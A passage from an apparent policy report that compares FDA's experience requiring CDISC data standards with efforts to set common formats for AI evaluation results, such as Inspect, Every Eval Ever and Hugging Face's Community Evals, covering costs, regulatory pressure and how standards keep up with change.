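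The threat of rejection probably made more difference than the free tools FDA had given companies, which included instructions for creating the missing file. Those tools were available by June, but the failure rate was still 43% in early September.

Such checks can enforce the use of a format, but cannot make two companies apply it in the same way.

### Who paid?

CDISC gives its standards away, so a company can benefit from them without helping to write them. That makes it hard to raise money for new ones. The disease guides, which were short of money at the start, drew on support from FDA, large drug companies and a patient foundation. Much of the work was unpaid. Rebecca Kush told an Institute of Medicine workshop that CDISC's standards needed expert input from thousands of volunteers.

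C-Path's consortia were one way to share the expense. Carolyn Compton told the workshop that they created "shared risk and shared cost". The arrangement suits companies that all need the same standard but would gain little by owning it.

Each company also had to pay for its own new software, training and conversion. No figure covers the whole industry, but FDA converted old applications at roughly $70,000 each, which gives some idea of what it costs to standardise data late.

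The requirement mostly did not apply to academic groups, because FDA exempts applications to study products that nobody intends to sell. Few had the means to comply anyway. Between fiscal years 2012 and 2016, 90% of researchers' applications to test a drug in people arrived on paper, compared with 19% of companies'. Booz Allen suggested that researchers lacked the resources or knowledge to apply electronically.

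In a discussion that the National Academies summarised, a speaker named Humphreys said that companies seeking to license a drug had standards to follow, while academic researchers had not agreed on any. Japan's regulator requires CDISC standards in drug applications, but a separate research agency only promotes their use in academic studies, according to *Current Status, Challenges, and Opportunities Associated with Implementing CDISC Standards* (Nagai, Ito and colleagues, 2026).

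### What pushes AI evaluators towards a common format?

Several developments make it easier or more rewarding for AI evaluators to use a common format. Converters reduce the work of joining Every Eval Ever or moving a benchmark to Harbor, but they don't give anyone a reason to join. Free access to CDISC's standards was likewise not enough to get companies to use SEND.

Hugging Face offers visibility as a reason to adopt a standard. In February 2026, the month Every Eval Ever launched, Hugging Face introduced Community Evals, which gathers a benchmark's scores from across its site into a leaderboard. The EvalEval Coalition explains that a benchmark's owner registers it by adding a file in Inspect's format that describes how to run the test. Anyone can then propose a score for a model's page. A badge shows whether the score came from the model's author or someone else, or whether it has been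 independently verified.

Hugging Face's Community Evals requires a format, but the requirement is light. A score needs only three fields, and the link to a full Every Eval Ever record is optional. The model's author can also hide results. Scores appear on a model's Hugging Face page, and closed models generally don't have one, so Community Evals has the least influence over the companies with the strongest models.

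Government institutes influence formats by example. UK AISI publishes Inspect and uses it for its own tests, and METR and Apollo Research have since adopted it. FDA needed companies to use SDTM because its reviewers had to read the companies' data. But an institute that runs a test itself gets the logs in the format it prefers, so it has less reason to ask developers to change theirs.

Official guidance concerns disclosure more than format. NIST's draft on benchmark testing is voluntary, and NIST describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, calls for reproducible evaluations of the models that pose the greatest risks. Signatories also have to report on these evaluations to the EU's AI Office, but they can do both the evaluations and the reporting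 with logs in any format.

Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither commitment specifies how a company records its test results, although an auditor who works for several companies would have a practical reason to want one format.

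Three bills in Congress would give the government powers closer to FDA's. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the bills is law, and none of these provisions specifies a data format. A regulator with such powers could later require one, as FDA did.

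| Source of pressure | Who has to comply | Does it require a format or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Converters | Nobody | Neither |
| Hugging Face's Community Evals | Anyone who wants a benchmark or score to appear | A format, with few compulsory fields |
| Government institutes' use of Inspect | The institutes' own testers | A format for their own tests |
| NIST's guidance | Nobody | Neither, but it recommends disclosure |
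| EU code | Developers that sign | Disclosure, to the AI Office |
| White House commitments | Six companies | Neither, but they provide for audits |
| Bills in Congress | Nobody yet | No format; disclosure would depend on the final law |

FDA could keep a drug off the market, and it had to analyse data that rival companies had produced. None of the AI bodies in the table yet has both that power and that need. Experience with SDTM suggests that a large share of evaluators could still adopt formats such as Inspect's voluntarily, but SEND suggests that a format may hardly spread at all if it mainly benefits people other than those who use it.

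### Could a standard keep up with AI?

A requirement takes effect slowly. FDA's 2021 guidance includes a worked timetable for a new version of an existing standard and for an entirely new one, both published on 15 February 2024:

| Step | New version | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body publishes it | February 2024 | February 2024 |
| FDA announces that it supports it | May 2025 | May 2025 |
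| Notice period begins | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Required for studies that start after | March 2027 | March 2028 |

Testing causes part of the delay before FDA's announcement. In 2016, for example, FDA tested 16 disease standards and updated its guide for five disease areas.

AI evaluation would change a great deal in the four years that FDA's timetable allows. METR published its Task Standard in 2024, so on that timetable evaluators would have to start using it in 2028, more than two years after METR itself had moved to Inspect.

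AI benchmarks may change too quickly for a standard to be written in time. The second Alzheimer's guide took more than 12 months, but the disease did not change in that time. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.1 in May 2026 to version 4.0 before the end of the year, so a guide to recording the results of one version might appear after most evaluators had moved to the next.

The usual reply is that a standard can fix a small core and let the rest change. SDTM provides some evidence for this. Booz Allen compared SDTM's 44 domains with the analyses in FDA's standard clinical review and found that most of the analyses depended on four domains: participants' characteristics, whether they completed the trial, and two records of the doses they received. The analyses that varied by disease were mainly those of whether the drug worked. In AI evaluation, the core might be the exact model, its input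 and output, the score and the date. Details specific to a benchmark or scaffold could go in extensions.

CDISC and Every Eval Ever both leave some room for their standards to change. When CDISC's Alzheimer's guide added biomarkers, companies did not have to discard the data they had already recorded. Every Eval Ever labels each record with its schema version and leaves room for extra details. CDISC's SDTM standard has lasted well. Debbeti (2026), a statistical programmer, wrote that it is now getting its most significant overhaul after two decades.

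Old versions of a standard also have to be retired, or analysts will have to support all of them. FDA (2020) announced when it would stop supporting one old version of SDTM's implementation guide. Before such a cutoff, companies can choose among the supported versions. This makes each change easier for them, but anyone pooling trials has to work with data in several versions. Companies in the R&D World survey listed multiple versions among their difficulties.

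The reply is weaker if the core changes. A clinical trial will always have participants, but an AI product may send each request to a different model, and each Every Eval Ever record can describe only one model. Adding a field for a new kind of score would be simple, but changing the definition of what is being tested would affect every record and every program that reads them.

### When a requirement outgrows its purpose

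FDA's experience with real-world data shows the danger of requiring a format that wasn't designed for the data. When FDA proposed rules for submitting data from ordinary medical care, drug companies and data firms objected that its existing standards were a poor fit. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Current Technical Standards Not A Good Fit For Real-World Data* reports their argument that converting the data would lose detail and create new opportunities for human error. Duke-Margolis later raised a similar concern about lost information.

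The objectors had an interest in opposing the conversion because they would have had to pay for it. Their complaint is still plausible, since converting old trials to a common form can lose information in the same way. The requirement made the problem harder to avoid, because FDA's 2021 guidance does not allow waivers for data that follow none of its supported standards.

FDA has been looking for a way around the problem. It has asked for comments on FHIR and is working with other US health agencies to map several medical record formats, including OMOP, to one another and to SDTM. The mapping project is in its third phase, but FDA issued no new guidance on real-world data in 2025.

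SDTM was already well established for trials when FDA made it compulsory, so the complaint is more about scope than timing. An AI rule could have the same problem sooner. If a regulator required every evaluator to use a format designed for testing a single model that reads and writes text, evaluators would have to fit results from groups of cooperating agents into it, and might lose the record of which agent did what.
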